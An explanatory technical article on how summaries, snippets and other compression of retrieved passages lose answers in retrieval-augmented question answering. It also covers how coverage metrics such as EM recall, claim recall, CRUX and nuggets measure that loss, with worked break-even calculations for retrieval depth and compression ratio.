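# Summaries and snippets as lossy compression of retrieved passages in language-model question answering

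## Why retrieved passages are shortened before a model reads them

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds text relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from that text. The model then doesn't depend only on its training, which helps with recent events and private documents. Many such systems shorten the text before the model reads it, either by summarizing it or by copying out the sentences that seem to matter, and this loses some of what the text said.

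Most later work builds on the approaches set out in two 2023 papers. In May, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* and prompted an off-the-shelf chat model to shorten the passages. In October, Xu, Shi and Choi (2023) trained small models to shorten them in *RECOMP*. Researchers still include RECOMP in their lists of methods, for instance in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

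### From question to answer

The builder of a question-answering system cuts documents into passages before any question arrives. Gao and colleagues used 100-word passages, 21 million from Wikipedia and, for broader questions, 899 million from a filtered copy of the web. They chose that length because short passages are easy for a person to check and more of them fit into the model's input.

A program called the retriever scores the passages against the question and returns the best ones in order. Some retrievers, such as BM25, score passages by the words they share with the question. Others compare vectors, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the system joins the top k passages to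 the question and a language model generates the answer from the combined text. The combined text is the prompt, and the model is the reader.

A retriever only estimates which passages are relevant, so the passage with the answer may rank first or fortieth, or be missed altogether. On one of the ALCE question sets, the better retriever's top five passages contained 56.8% of the answers and its top twenty contained 70.3%, which is a good reason to give the model more than a handful.

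A compressor C shortens the retriever's passages before they reach the reader R. For a question q and passages d₁ … dₖ, a system without compression computes R(q, d₁ … dₖ), and one with compression computes R(q, C(q, d₁ … dₖ)). C usually takes the question as an input because the question determines which details are needed. The reader receives C's output instead of the original passages, so if C drops a detail, the reader can supply it only from its training.

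### Tokens and the context window

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, 100-word Wikipedia passages averaged 141 tokens. The context window limits how many tokens a model can handle at once. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* defines it as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. Retrieved passages must therefore share the window with instructions, earlier messages, other documents, tool results and any reasoning the model writes before it answers.

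In 2023, the main model in the ALCE experiments had a context window of only about 4,000 tokens, into which Gao and colleagues could safely fit five passages. Five passages take only about 700 tokens, but the prompt also held two worked examples to show the model what a good answer looks like. If each example includes five passages of its own, the passages alone take about 2,100 tokens, and the instructions, the example answers and the new answer still need space.

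Context windows are now far larger. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million tokens for each of its four current Claude models. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text. A hundred passages of 141 tokens each would fill 1.4% of a million-token window.

### What shortening is for

Developers of question-answering systems shorten retrieved text to fit more passages into the model's context, to lower the cost of processing them, and to remove distractors, which are passages that look relevant but don't help answer the question.

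The original reason for shortening passages, in ALCE, was to fit more of them into the model's context window. Summaries and snippets made the passages of one ALCE question set six times shorter on average. Larger windows weaken this reason more than any other, and it has nearly disappeared for questions over short passages when a current commercial model reads them. It still matters somewhat when the reader is a small model with a short window, when the evidence consists of whole reports, or when a long-running agent has already filled much of the window with earlier work.

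A large context window lets a builder send more tokens, but providers still charge for each one. *Contextual Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Verma, 2024) notes that the computation for self-attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the input's length. The price per token can also rise with length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, which doubles for the whole request once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The input cost is $2.72 for a prompt at that threshold and $18.44 for one at the model's maximum of 922,000 tokens.

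Compression saves less than these prices suggest, because the compressor has to read the full text too. For a million questions with a hundred passages each, reading the full text with Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $113,000 at Anthropic's price of $8 per million input tokens. If Fable 5.2 also wrote the summaries, the builder would still pay that sum, plus the cost of writing the summaries and reading them. If Claude Haiku 5.5 instead shortens everything to a sixth, at its lowest listed prices of 10 cents per million tokens read and 50 cents per million written, that step costs about $2,600. Fable 5.2 then reads the result for about $18,800, for a total near $21,000. If Haiku 5.5 were the reader as well, reading the uncompressed text would cost only about $1,400, and compression would cost more than it saved.

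Shortening passages saves money only if the compressor costs much less to run than the reader model, which is why Xu and colleagues kept theirs small. Similarly, it reduces delay only if compressing the passages takes less time than it saves the reader model. According to *EnComp* (2026), methods that write summaries remove many tokens but often add computation and delay.

Distractors are the reason for shortening passages that large context windows weaken least. More room may make them a bigger problem, because a builder with space for a hundred passages is likely to send a hundred. Yu, Zhong and Zou (2026) describe the conflict in *RAGOCR*: "more context helps, but longer context hurts". There was already a sign of it in 2023, when ChatGPT's answers to explanatory questions from the ALCE benchmark covered 18.6% of the expected claims with no passages and 12.0% with five retrieved passages.

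An experiment in *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) helps separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of distractors. It tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions that included some from Natural Questions, a set built from real Google searches. The prompts ran from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with varying shares of hard and easy distractors. When all the distractors were easy, accuracy fell only from 89.0% in the shortest prompts to 87.0% in the longest. When 80% of them were hard, it fell from 84.0% to 62.5%.

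Accuracy also drops steeply with the first hard distractors. In the longest prompts, a 10% share lowered it to 72.5%, a drop that accounts for more than half of the total loss. Filtering a long prompt to cut the hard share from 80% to 20% would raise accuracy only from 62.5% to 70.5%, and most of the possible gain would come from removing the last few hard distractors. Shortening the prompt looks like the better protection, since at 4,000 tokens even an 80% share lowered accuracy by only five points.

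*UNREAL* (2026) kept the passage with the answer in every prompt and varied the passages around it. Passages chosen by a retriever lowered scores more than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as the space allotted to passages grew. This is probably because a retriever selects passages that resemble an answer, so even the wrong ones look like answers.

This reason for shortening passages may weaken over time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dates from 2024, and its losses are probably larger than those of the best current readers, although Anthropic still warns developers that accuracy declines as the token count grows. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that adding documents without the answer cut a base model's factual scores by 30–40% relative to providing no documents. After the model was trained on examples that included irrelevant documents, the drop was 10%. Developers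 who can retrain the reader therefore have an alternative to compression, which relies on a compressor, often a weaker model, to decide what to delete and leaves the reader unable to detect its mistakes.

### One passage, shortened two ways

Compression is lossless when the original can come back exactly, as a document does from a zip file. It is lossy when no procedure can restore the original from what remains. Gao and colleagues called both summaries and snippets "lossy compressions". An invented passage of 100 words makes the losses easier to see:

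> Skerrin Point Lighthouse stands on the north coast of Valmory. The engineer Ada Thorne began the tower in 1868, and keepers first lit its lamp on 3 March 1871. A storm destroyed the lantern room in 1902. Thorne's son Edwin rebuilt it two years later in cast iron, which raised the light from 31 to 34 metres. The harbour board automated the lamp in 1978. Volunteers opened the tower to visitors in 1994, although the upper gallery stayed shut until 2006. Some local histories date the first lighting to 1870, but the keepers' log for that winter contradicts them.

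Suppose the question is "When did Skerrin Point Lighthouse open?" It has two reasonable answers, 1871 for ships and 1994 for visitors. A summary written for this question might run:

> Ada Thorne's lighthouse at Skerrin Point entered service in March 1871 and has admitted visitors since 1994.

The summary has 17 words, a compression ratio of about 6, and contains both answers. It omits the closed gallery, the day of the first lighting, and the disputed date of 1870, so a reader that finds 1870 in another passage can't tell which year to trust. Because a summary is newly written text, it can also add claims. Here, "has admitted visitors since 1994" implies that the tower stayed open, which the passage never states.

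A snippet copies instead:

> Volunteers opened the tower to visitors in 1994, although the upper gallery stayed shut until 2006.

Every word of the snippet comes from the passage, and it keeps the warning about the gallery. But it omits the answer, 1871, and the name of the lighthouse, so a model that sees it among twenty other sentences has to work out which tower it describes. The sentence "Her son Edwin rebuilt it two years later" would be even less clear on its own, because a model couldn't tell whose son Edwin was, what he rebuilt, or in which year. Some systems resolve such references before they pass the snippet on.

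Names and figures are the details most often lost. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) warns that pruning or abstracting too hard can discard "critical fine-grained entities". Whether a loss matters depends on the question. Both of the shortened versions above would be useless for a question about the height of the light at Skerrin Point. Liu and colleagues traced a reader model's attention while it answered a question about the occupation of a naval officer's grandson from an uncompressed passage. The attention peaked sharply on the words that gave the evidence and was negligible over the rest. This is a single illustration, but it suggests why a system can sometimes discard most of a passage and still answer correctly.

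### Pruned tokens and vectors

Token pruning deletes words or parts of words that a small model can easily predict or that a trained classifier marks as dispensable. This leaves something like "Thorne began tower 1868, first lit lamp 3 March 1871". Compression into vectors replaces the passage's text with a short series of vectors that the reader model takes directly as input.

Researchers call the second family, which uses vectors, soft compression, and they group summaries, snippets and pruned text as hard compression. In the trade-off that *AdaMem* (2026) describes, hard compression produces text that a person can inspect and almost any reader model can use, but the model must process that text afresh for each question, which limits how high the compression ratio can go. Vectors can be much more compact. According to *EnComp*, they suit a fixed collection, whose vectors can be computed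 in advance, and a reader model adapted to use them. Liu and colleagues note that earlier soft compression systems often did worse than plain retrieval with the full text.

### The question sets

How much a shortened passage can afford to lose depends heavily on what a question asks for. Seven sets of questions recur in the research on compression:

- **ASQA** has ambiguous questions with several short answers. "When did the US break away from England?" could mean the declaration of independence in 1776 or the peace treaty of 1783.
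- **QAMPARI** asks for lists, such as the films in which Gong Li appeared. A question has 13 answers on average, drawn from different passages.
- **ELI5** comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and asks for explanations, for example of how student loans affect getting a mortgage.
- **Natural Questions** consists of queries that people typed into Google, most of them with one short answer in Wikipedia.
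- **TriviaQA** collects questions that quiz enthusiasts wrote, again with short answers.
- **HotpotQA** has questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles, for instance to find a person through a film and then that person's birthplace.
- **MuSiQue** chains two to four simple questions into one, so that each step depends on the answer to an earlier one and a single missing passage can break the chain.

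## Measuring whether the evidence contains the answers

When a question-answering system leaves out an answer, the retriever may have missed it, the compressor may have deleted it, or the reader may have overlooked it. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs a measure of coverage, the share of a question's required answers that a text contains, and needs to apply it to any text T, whether T is a set of passages, their summaries or the final answer. The measures in use all have the form

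Cov(T) = (required items that T contains) / (required items)

Measures of whether a text contains the answers differ in what they count as an item (a string, a claim, a question or a fact) and in how they test whether the text contains it. Every test produces some false misses, where it doesn't find an item that is in the text, and some false hits, where it finds an item that isn't there. Shortening a text changes how often each error happens, so a measure that works well on full passages can be inaccurate on their summaries.

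### Matching strings

The simplest measure is exact match recall, or EM recall. ASQA lists aliases for each of a question's short answers. For a question with n answers,

EM recall(T) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [some alias of answer i is a substring of T]

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Gao and colleagues normalise both sides before they compare them, which in the standard procedure means putting everything in lower case and removing punctuation and articles. For "When did the US break away from England?", a text with 1776 but not 1783 scores 0.5. The same calculation on the top k passages gives recall at k, on which the choice of how many passages to retrieve depends.

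EM recall is fast, needs no model and gives the same result every time. It produces a false miss when a text states the fact in other words, such as "two dozen" for 24, and a false hit when the answer string appears in the text with an unrelated meaning. For example, after normalisation, the answer "US" matches part of "famous". Matching whole words prevents that error, but a year that refers to some other event still counts as a hit.

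In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often these errors occur. They labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand, according to whether the context held enough information to answer the question. They deliberately made the set hard by including contexts that mention the right names but don't answer the question. Their published rates imply 62 sufficient contexts and 53 insufficient ones.

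| Test | Sufficient contexts found (of 62) | False hits (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer appears as a string | 47 | 7 |
| Entailment model, given the reference answer | 45 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example | 58 | 4 |

String matching did better than one might expect, and most of its errors were sufficient contexts that it marked insufficient. Some of these errors come from the labels, which count a context as sufficient if it supports any plausible answer. If the context describes one person and the reference answer concerns another with the same name, string matching and entailment both reject a context that a human reader would accept. Gemini wasn't given a reference answer, so this mismatch couldn't affect it.

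A snippet keeps the exact strings of its source, while a summary may preserve a fact in different words. Comparing the two by EM recall, which relies on string matching, therefore gives snippets an advantage that may be unfair.

EM recall also favours long texts, because it counts matching answers and does not penalise anything else in the text. Gao and colleagues returned the top-ranked passage, unchanged, as the answer to each ASQA question. This scored 35.1, not far below the 40.4 for answers that ChatGPT wrote from five passages. The first two sentences of the same passage scored 18.9. A coverage score for a compressed text therefore means little unless the compression ratio is also reported.

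### Full marks for five answers

People who ask a list question, like those in QAMPARI, are often happy with a few answers. Gao and colleagues therefore set recall to 100% once a response includes five correct answers, and call the measure recall-5. If c is the number of correct answers and n the number required, a formula that rises evenly up to that point is

recall-5 = min(c, 5) / min(n, 5)

Recall-5's cap makes sense for a final answer but is a poor choice for evidence. Suppose the retrieved passages contain 10 of an actor's 13 films and their summaries contain 5. Recall-5 is 100% for both, even though the compressor has lost half of what the retriever found. Uncapped recall, c/n, falls from 77% to 38%. This kind of loss is most likely on list questions, because every summary can drop an answer. It seems better to use c/n for retrieved and compressed text and keep recall-5 for the final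 response.

Neither version penalises wrong entries. QAMPARI has a separate precision score for that, the share of the listed answers that are correct.

### Claims and entailment

The reference answers in ELI5 are Reddit replies averaging 131 words, so there is no short string to look for, and a good passage may explain the same thing in entirely different words. ELI5 scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Gao and colleagues rejected this measure because a system can score well without answering the question. The top passage from a keyword search, returned as the answer, scored 19.1. ChatGPT's written answers scored 20.6, and answers from LLaMA-13B, a small open model, scored only 16.2.

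Their replacement is claim recall. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, reads the question and the reference answer and writes three short claims, with three hand-made examples to guide it. An entailment model called TRUE then takes T as its premise and judges whether T supports each claim:

claim recall(T) = (1/3) × Σⱼ [T entails claim j]

On this measure, the top passage scored 3.0, LLaMA-13B 3.9 and ChatGPT 12.0. When ChatGPT received the five passages that covered the most claims, its score rose to 21.3, while its ROUGE-L rose only from 20.6 to 21.2.

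Gao and colleagues checked both steps by hand. They judged 112 of 120 generated claims to be relevant to the question and faithful to the reference answer. The entailment model was less reliable, agreeing with their labels on 96 of 120 output-claim pairs (80.0%).

That is a high error rate for scores between 3 and 21. If the model were wrong equally often in both directions, a text that supported no claims would score about 20. The top passage scored only 3.0, which suggests that most of the errors are false misses. Joren and colleagues tested the same model and also found more misses (17) than false hits (3). Claim recall is therefore probably too low for every system, and comparisons between systems are more reliable than the absolute values.

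The claims come from one person's reply, so a passage with a different but correct explanation scores zero, a weakness that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. There is also no partial credit within a claim. If a claim links student loans to the debt-to-income ratio, and that ratio to the size of a mortgage, a summary that keeps only the first link gets no credit for that claim.

### Sub-questions and CRUX

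An evaluator can test whether a text answers a question instead of whether it supports a statement. Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025) built the CRUX framework on this idea in *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*. They started with human-written summaries, each covering several news articles, from two older collections, DUC and Multi-News. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, used each summary to generate a broad report request and 10 or 15 sub-questions that the summary should answer. The model also turned the source articles into passages that make sense on their own.

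The same model then graded how well each source passage answers each sub-question, from 0 for nothing relevant to 5 for a complete and accurate answer. A grade of 3 means partly complete, with noticeable gaps, and is enough to count. The framework discards sub-questions that no source passage can answer. If g(p, q) is the grade of passage p on sub-question q, and Q is the set that remains, then

Cov(T) = (number of q in Q for which the highest g(p, q) over all p in T is at least 3) / |Q|

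The formula takes the highest single grade, so two passages that each contain half of an answer can both fail. A summary that combines them can pass and therefore score higher than the text it came from.

A second measure, density, relates coverage to length. It compares T with an ideal set of passages T*, the oracle, which is a small set chosen to answer every sub-question:

Den(T) = √[ (Cov(T) / tokens in T) ÷ (Cov(T*) / tokens in T*) ]

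Density can rise even when compression removes many of the answers. It grows with the square root of coverage divided by length, so there are diminishing returns. If a compressor shortens a text by a factor of r and keeps a share s of its answers, density is multiplied by √(r × s). At a ratio of 6, a compressor that loses a quarter of the answers still more than doubles the density, since √(6 × 0.75) is about 2.1. At that ratio, density rises as long as more than one answer in six survives. Density can help when choosing between two texts with equal coverage, but it shouldn't replace coverage.

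Ju and colleagues gave several kinds of evidence to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and scored its reports with the same sub-questions. These are the results on DUC, in percent:

| Evidence given to the reader | Coverage of the evidence | Coverage of the report |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.7 |
| BM25 keyword search | 44.4 | 35.8 |
| Pipeline with the highest evidence coverage | 56.6 | 44.4 |
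| Oracle passages | 100 | 64.6 |

Even the best ordinary retrieval found little more than half of what the report needed. The last row may matter more to someone tuning a compressor. The reader was given every answer and allowed to write as much text as it had received, but its report still answered fewer than two thirds of the sub-questions. Not all of this loss is reader error, because the reader was given only the broad request, not the sub-questions, and may have included details that the human summary left out. A stronger reader would probably lose fewer answers.

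The model's grades tend to be lower than people's. Ju and colleagues asked human annotators to grade 226 pairs of a passage and a sub-question. Of the pairs that people considered answerable, the model graded only about 40% as answerable. It agreed better with the annotators on whole reports, where its coverage scores correlated with theirs at 0.8 or above. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

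One example from Ju and colleagues concerns a news story about a school-leaver whose graduation speech ended in a dance routine. Three passages together answered all eight sub-questions, but the grading model found only four of the answers in the human summary from which the sub-questions came. Ju and colleagues reread the summary and found three of the missing answers stated plainly, including the name of the song. An evaluator measuring compression would have computed a survival rate of 50% for a summary that kept at least seven of the eight answers. Good summaries are meant to be dense, and Ju and colleagues suspect that the grading model overlooks details in dense text.

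Such cases are probably uncommon. Human summaries scored 95.3 on DUC and 94.1 on Multi-News, so about one answer in twenty is missed this way. But the error lowers the summary's score and not the passages', so it can't be distinguished from a loss from compression. Grading a long summary a few sentences at a time should reduce the error.

Ju, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Coverage*, later used sub-question grades to train a retriever that raised the coverage of relevant facts by 10% over strong alternatives. A component trained on a model's grades may learn that model's mistakes, so it needs to be tested with a different judge or with human labels.

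### Nuggets and CoverageBench

Nuggets are the oldest of these items. A nugget is a fact that a person can mark as present in a response or absent from it. Assessors have used nuggets since 2003 at TREC, a yearly series of search evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. They label a nugget "vital" if a good answer must include it and "okay" if it is worthwhile but not essential.

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated both steps with GPT-4o. The model reads the relevant documents, revises a list of up to 30 nuggets as it goes, labels each one vital or okay, and keeps at most 20. It then compares the list with an answer and marks each nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported. Two scores follow:

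A_strict = (nuggets fully supported) / (all nuggets)

V_strict = (vital nuggets fully supported) / (vital nuggets)

One example has five nuggets for the question of how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, four vital and one okay. An answer fully supported two of the vital nuggets, that rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans and that their involvement was crucial to the trade's scale. It partly supported a third, that they exchanged slaves for firearms, and also partly supported the okay nugget. Counting only full support, V_strict is 2/4 for the vital nuggets and A_strict is 2/5 for all five. Using both scores helps in evaluating compression, because a compressor that lowers A_strict but not V_strict is dropping okay nuggets, which matter less than vital ones.

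The automatic scores ranked whole systems much as people did. For V_strict, Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.887 between the fully automatic procedure and one in which assessors edited the nuggets and marked the answers. Within single questions, τ averaged only 0.490, but it rose to 0.662 when people edited the nuggets and the model only marked the answers. Editing a list of nuggets took about an hour per question, compared with two and a half hours to write one from scratch. That hour seems worthwhile for a test set that a builder will use many times.

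The model also grades more strictly than the human assessors. Given the same edited nuggets, the assessors marked 35.6% as fully supported and the model marked 27.2%, mostly because it chose "partially supported" more often. The strict scores count partial support as zero, whereas *Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit and weights each nugget from 1 to 3 by importance. When they changed the judge model, the absolute scores changed but the main trend did not. Scores for full text and compressed text are therefore comparable only if the same judge produced both.

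Builders who don't want to write their own nuggets can use existing ones. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) adapts seven existing collections, with 334 questions in total, and links each nugget to the documents that contain it. The collections average from about 6 to 30 nuggets per question. The main measure, subtopic recall at 20, is the share of a question's nuggets that appear in the top 20 documents. A second measure, α-nDCG, also accounts for rank and gives less credit each time a lower-ranked document repeats a nugget.

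These scores can disagree with ordinary relevance scores, which rate each document alone. On one collection, a reranking model left the relevance score almost unchanged, at 0.821 against 0.819, while subtopic recall fell from 0.836 to 0.786. The model had filled the top 20 with relevant documents that repeated one another.

CoverageBench links nuggets to full documents, so an evaluator can look up the coverage of retrieved text but has to run a judge on the summaries. A model made the links for part of the benchmark, and on one collection only 69% of the documents it accepted were ones that people had judged relevant. A false link credits the retrieved text with a nugget it lacks, so an evaluator who doesn't find the nugget in the summary wrongly counts it as lost in compression. Running the same judge on both texts at least avoids the mismatch between methods. One of the seven collections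 should probably be excluded because its nuggets are attributes such as world region and popularity, not facts that a summary could state.

### One question scored three ways

An invented example shows how far the measures can part. The question is "In which year did each of Valmory's four lighthouses enter service?" and the answers are Skerrin Point in 1871, Carrow Head in 1884, Inch Rock in 1902 and Port Dunmar in 1911. A retriever returns three passages:

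> 1. Skerrin Point entered service on 3 March 1871. Valmory's second lighthouse, at Carrow Head, entered service in 1884.
>
> 2. The lighthouse on Inch Rock entered service in May 1902. That November, a storm destroyed the lantern room at Skerrin Point.
>
> 3. Port Dunmar was the last of Valmory's lighthouses. Builders finished the tower in 1909, and it entered service in 1911.

A compressor turns them into three summaries:

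> 1. Skerrin Point entered service in 1871, and Carrow Head followed thirteen years later.
>
> 2. A storm destroyed the lantern room at Skerrin Point in November 1902.
>
> 3. Port Dunmar, the last of Valmory's lighthouses, entered service in the early 1910s.

The full passages contain all four answers, and any of the tests should score them 4 out of 4. The summaries actually contain two. The first states 1871 and gives enough information to calculate 1884 by addition. The second omits Inch Rock, and the third doesn't give the exact year.

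| Answer | Really there? | Year as a substring | Claim entailed | Sub-question grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skerrin Point, 1871 | yes | hit | hit | 5, hit |
| Carrow Head, 1884 | yes | false miss | false miss | 4, hit |
| Inch Rock, 1902 | no | false hit | miss | 0, miss |
| Port Dunmar, 1911 | no | miss | miss | 3, false hit |
| Coverage | 2/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The entailment and sub-question columns are judgements about how such models would probably respond, not results from running them. String matching misses 1884 because the text says "thirteen years later", and it wrongly counts a match for 1902 in a sentence about a storm. An entailment model rejects the storm sentence as irrelevant, but a small one may well fail to add 13 to 1871. A grading model can do the sum, but it gives "the early 1910s" a 3, the score for a partial answer with a noticeable gap, and a 3 passes the threshold.

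The survival rate is 50%, 25% or 75%, depending on the test. String matching gets the right total but misjudges two of the four answers, because its errors cancel. Errors often cancel this way in an average over many questions. The score then looks sound, but the list of lost answers, which anyone trying to repair a compressor needs, is wrong.

A stricter threshold would deal with Port Dunmar, but it can also make the coverage of the evidence a worse predictor of the coverage of the report. When Ju and colleagues raised the threshold from 3 to 5 in CRUX, the rank correlation between the two fell from 0.676 to 0.562. For questions about exact years or amounts, asking for that precision in the sub-question ("In which exact year ...?") is probably simpler.

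### Three places to measure

Coverage needs measuring at three points: in the retrieved text, in the compressed text, and in the final answer, with the same items and the same judge each time. If the reader adds nothing from memory, the three are linked by a product:

answer coverage = retrieval coverage × survival rate × share of surviving answers that the reader uses

If the three factors are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.50, they multiply to 0.30, so the answer covers 30% of what it should. Measuring only the answer would give the 0.30 but wouldn't show which factor to work on.

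Measuring only the retrieved text takes little effort and needs no reader, and some evidence supports doing so. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of retrieving text across several report-writing systems and found that coverage of the retrieved documents predicted coverage of the reports better than relevance scores did. The link was weaker for systems that search repeatedly, because they can detect a gap and send a new query.

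Better evidence doesn't always improve the answer. In *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026) gave a small reader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ten documents per question. When their own method chose the documents, these contained 79.9% of the nuggets, and the reader included 32.6% of those in its answers. Choosing documents with the answer key raised coverage to 88.8% but lowered the share included to 27.5%. The final answers covered 26.6% and 24.7% of all the nuggets, respectively, a difference too small to be meaningful. Multiplying the documents' coverage by the share included gives 26.0% and 24.4%, close to the measured values.

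Asking the reader for eighteen sentences instead of twelve changed almost nothing, so lack of space didn't fully explain the loss at the reader. When the reader named the documents it had underused and then wrote again from the same text, V_strict rose from 0.338 to 0.424 over two rounds.

If a reader model does not use two thirds of the nuggets in its context, a compressor can delete many of those unused nuggets without changing the answer scores. The builder may conclude that the compression is harmless, then switch to a better reader that would have used the missing facts. Only a measurement on the compressed text can reveal the loss before the switch.

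A right answer doesn't prove that the evidence contained it, either. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient, partly from what they had learned in training. It's therefore worth recording the result for each required answer at each point, not only the averages.

| Retrieved text | Compressed text | Final answer | Likely cause |
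|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | The retriever missed it |
| yes | no | no | The compressor dropped it |
| yes | yes | no | The reader overlooked it |
| yes | no | yes | The reader remembered it, or the test made a false miss on the compressed text |
| no | yes | yes or no | The compressor added it, or one of the two tests was wrong |

The last two rows are the ones to read by hand. String matching would put Carrow Head in the fourth row, because 1884 is in the passage, seems to be absent from the summary, and appears in the answer once the reader has done the arithmetic.

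## Choosing how many passages to retrieve and how short to make them

A builder who compresses passages has to choose how many to retrieve and how much of each to keep. Retrieving more passages raises retrieval coverage, but shortening them lowers the survival rate. The chance that the answer reaches the model is the product of coverage and survival rate, so the best setting depends on how fast each changes.

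### How recall grows with depth

Gao and colleagues retrieved 100 passages for each ALCE question and measured recall at several depths. The figures for ASQA and QAMPARI come from GTR, a retriever that compares vectors, and those for ELI5 from BM25.

| Passages | ASQA (EM recall) | QAMPARI (recall-5) | ELI5 (claim recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.1 | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 24.7 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 56.8 | 31.6 | 9.6 |
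| 20 | 70.3 | 49.7 | 19.3 |
| 100 | 78.4 | 65.6 | 31.8 |

All three curves flatten as the number of passages grows. On ASQA, the fourth and fifth passages add about 3 points of recall each, passages 6 to 20 add 0.9 each, and passages 21 to 100 add 0.1 each. The chance that a passage contains an answer falls with its rank. Lower-ranked passages also tend to repeat answers from higher-ranked ones, which adds nothing to recall. Some answers never turn up because they are missing from the collection or are worded in a way that the retriever or the string test misses.

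Retrieving more passages raises recall by the most points on list questions, such as those in QAMPARI. Going from 5 to 100 passages adds 34 points on QAMPARI, where five passages rarely have room for all the answers to a question, and about 22 points on each of the other datasets. ELI5 has the largest proportional gain, since its recall starts very low and more than triples.

Much of this depth only makes up for poor ranking. Gao and colleagues also used the answer key to pick five passages out of each hundred. They started with the five with the highest individual recall, then swapped in others wherever that raised the combined recall. The final five matched the recall of all hundred passages on every question set. On ASQA, even the single best passage covered 63.8% of the answers, more than the retriever's top five did. A better ranking model is therefore an alternative to compression,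 and a perfect one would fit every answer the retriever found into a twentieth of the space.

### The break-even rule

Let R(m) be recall at m passages and s the survival rate, the share of those answers that the compressor keeps. The compressed text then covers s × R(m) of the required answers. If the alternative is k passages in full text, compression gives the higher coverage when

s × R(m) > R(k), or s > R(k) / R(m)

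For 5 full passages against 20 compressed ones on ASQA, the threshold is 56.8 / 70.3, or about 0.81. These are the thresholds for three comparisons:

| Comparison | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 full or 20 compressed | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 5 full or 100 compressed | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 20 full or 100 compressed | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

A compressor that loses a quarter of the answers would thus lower coverage on ASQA in the first comparison but raise it on the other two datasets. A builder can accept more loss when recall rises more steeply with the number of passages retrieved.

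The first row compares texts of different lengths. At a compression ratio of 6, twenty passages take up as much room as about 3.3 full passages, a third less than five full passages would. The thresholds fall to 0.72, 0.50 and 0.34 when the compressed twenty are compared with the top three passages in full, which take up slightly less room.

The same arithmetic helps to choose the compression ratio. The space taken by five full passages fits 20 passages compressed at a ratio of 4, or 100 at a ratio of 20. On ASQA, the higher ratio is worth using only if its survival rate is at least 90% of the lower ratio's. This threshold is 76% for QAMPARI and 61% for ELI5 (last row of the table). A ratio of 20 also leaves an average of only 7 tokens per passage, which is shorter than most sentences, so it can work only if the compressor returns nothing for most passages.

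### When the thresholds are too high or too low

The rule assumes that compression preserves answers equally well at every rank. It probably doesn't, because a lower-ranked passage is more likely to mention the answer in passing, where a compressor can easily drop it. On ASQA, the top five passages supply 56.8 points of recall and the next fifteen supply 13.5. If the compressor keeps 90% of the answers in the top five, it loses 5.7 points and has to keep at least 42% of the 13.5 to match the top five uncompressed. If it keeps less than 76% in the top five, even keeping every answer in the next fifteen can't make up the loss.

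This suggests leaving the top passages uncompressed and compressing only the rest. Three full passages plus twelve compressed at a ratio of 6 take as much space as five full passages. If recall on ASQA grows linearly with the logarithm of depth between the measured points, it is about 67.5 at 15 passages. To match the recall of five full passages, the compressor then has to keep only 36% of the answers that passages 4 to 15 add. If all the passages were compressed at the same ratio, 30 would fit in that space, but the compressor would have to keep 79% of all their answers.

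Repeated answers make compression safer than a passage-by-passage measurement suggests. If two passages contain the same answer and each copy has an independent 70% chance of surviving, at least one copy survives 91% of the time. The chances usually aren't independent, though, because a compressor that drops a date from one passage will often drop it from the next. Measuring s on the joined text, at the depth the system will use, accounts for this dependence.

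The cap in recall-5 makes the QAMPARI thresholds too strict. Suppose a question has 13 answers, of which the top five passages contain 4 and the top twenty contain 8. Recall-5 is 80% for the top five and 100% for the top twenty, so under the rule the survival rate must be above 0.8. But a compressor that keeps only 5 of the 8 answers still has a recall-5 of 100%, which beats the top five. Without the cap, the threshold would be 4/8, or 0.5.

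False hits from string matching have the opposite effect, because they are more likely in a longer text and so inflate R(m) more than R(k). The true thresholds for ASQA are therefore probably somewhat higher than those in the table.

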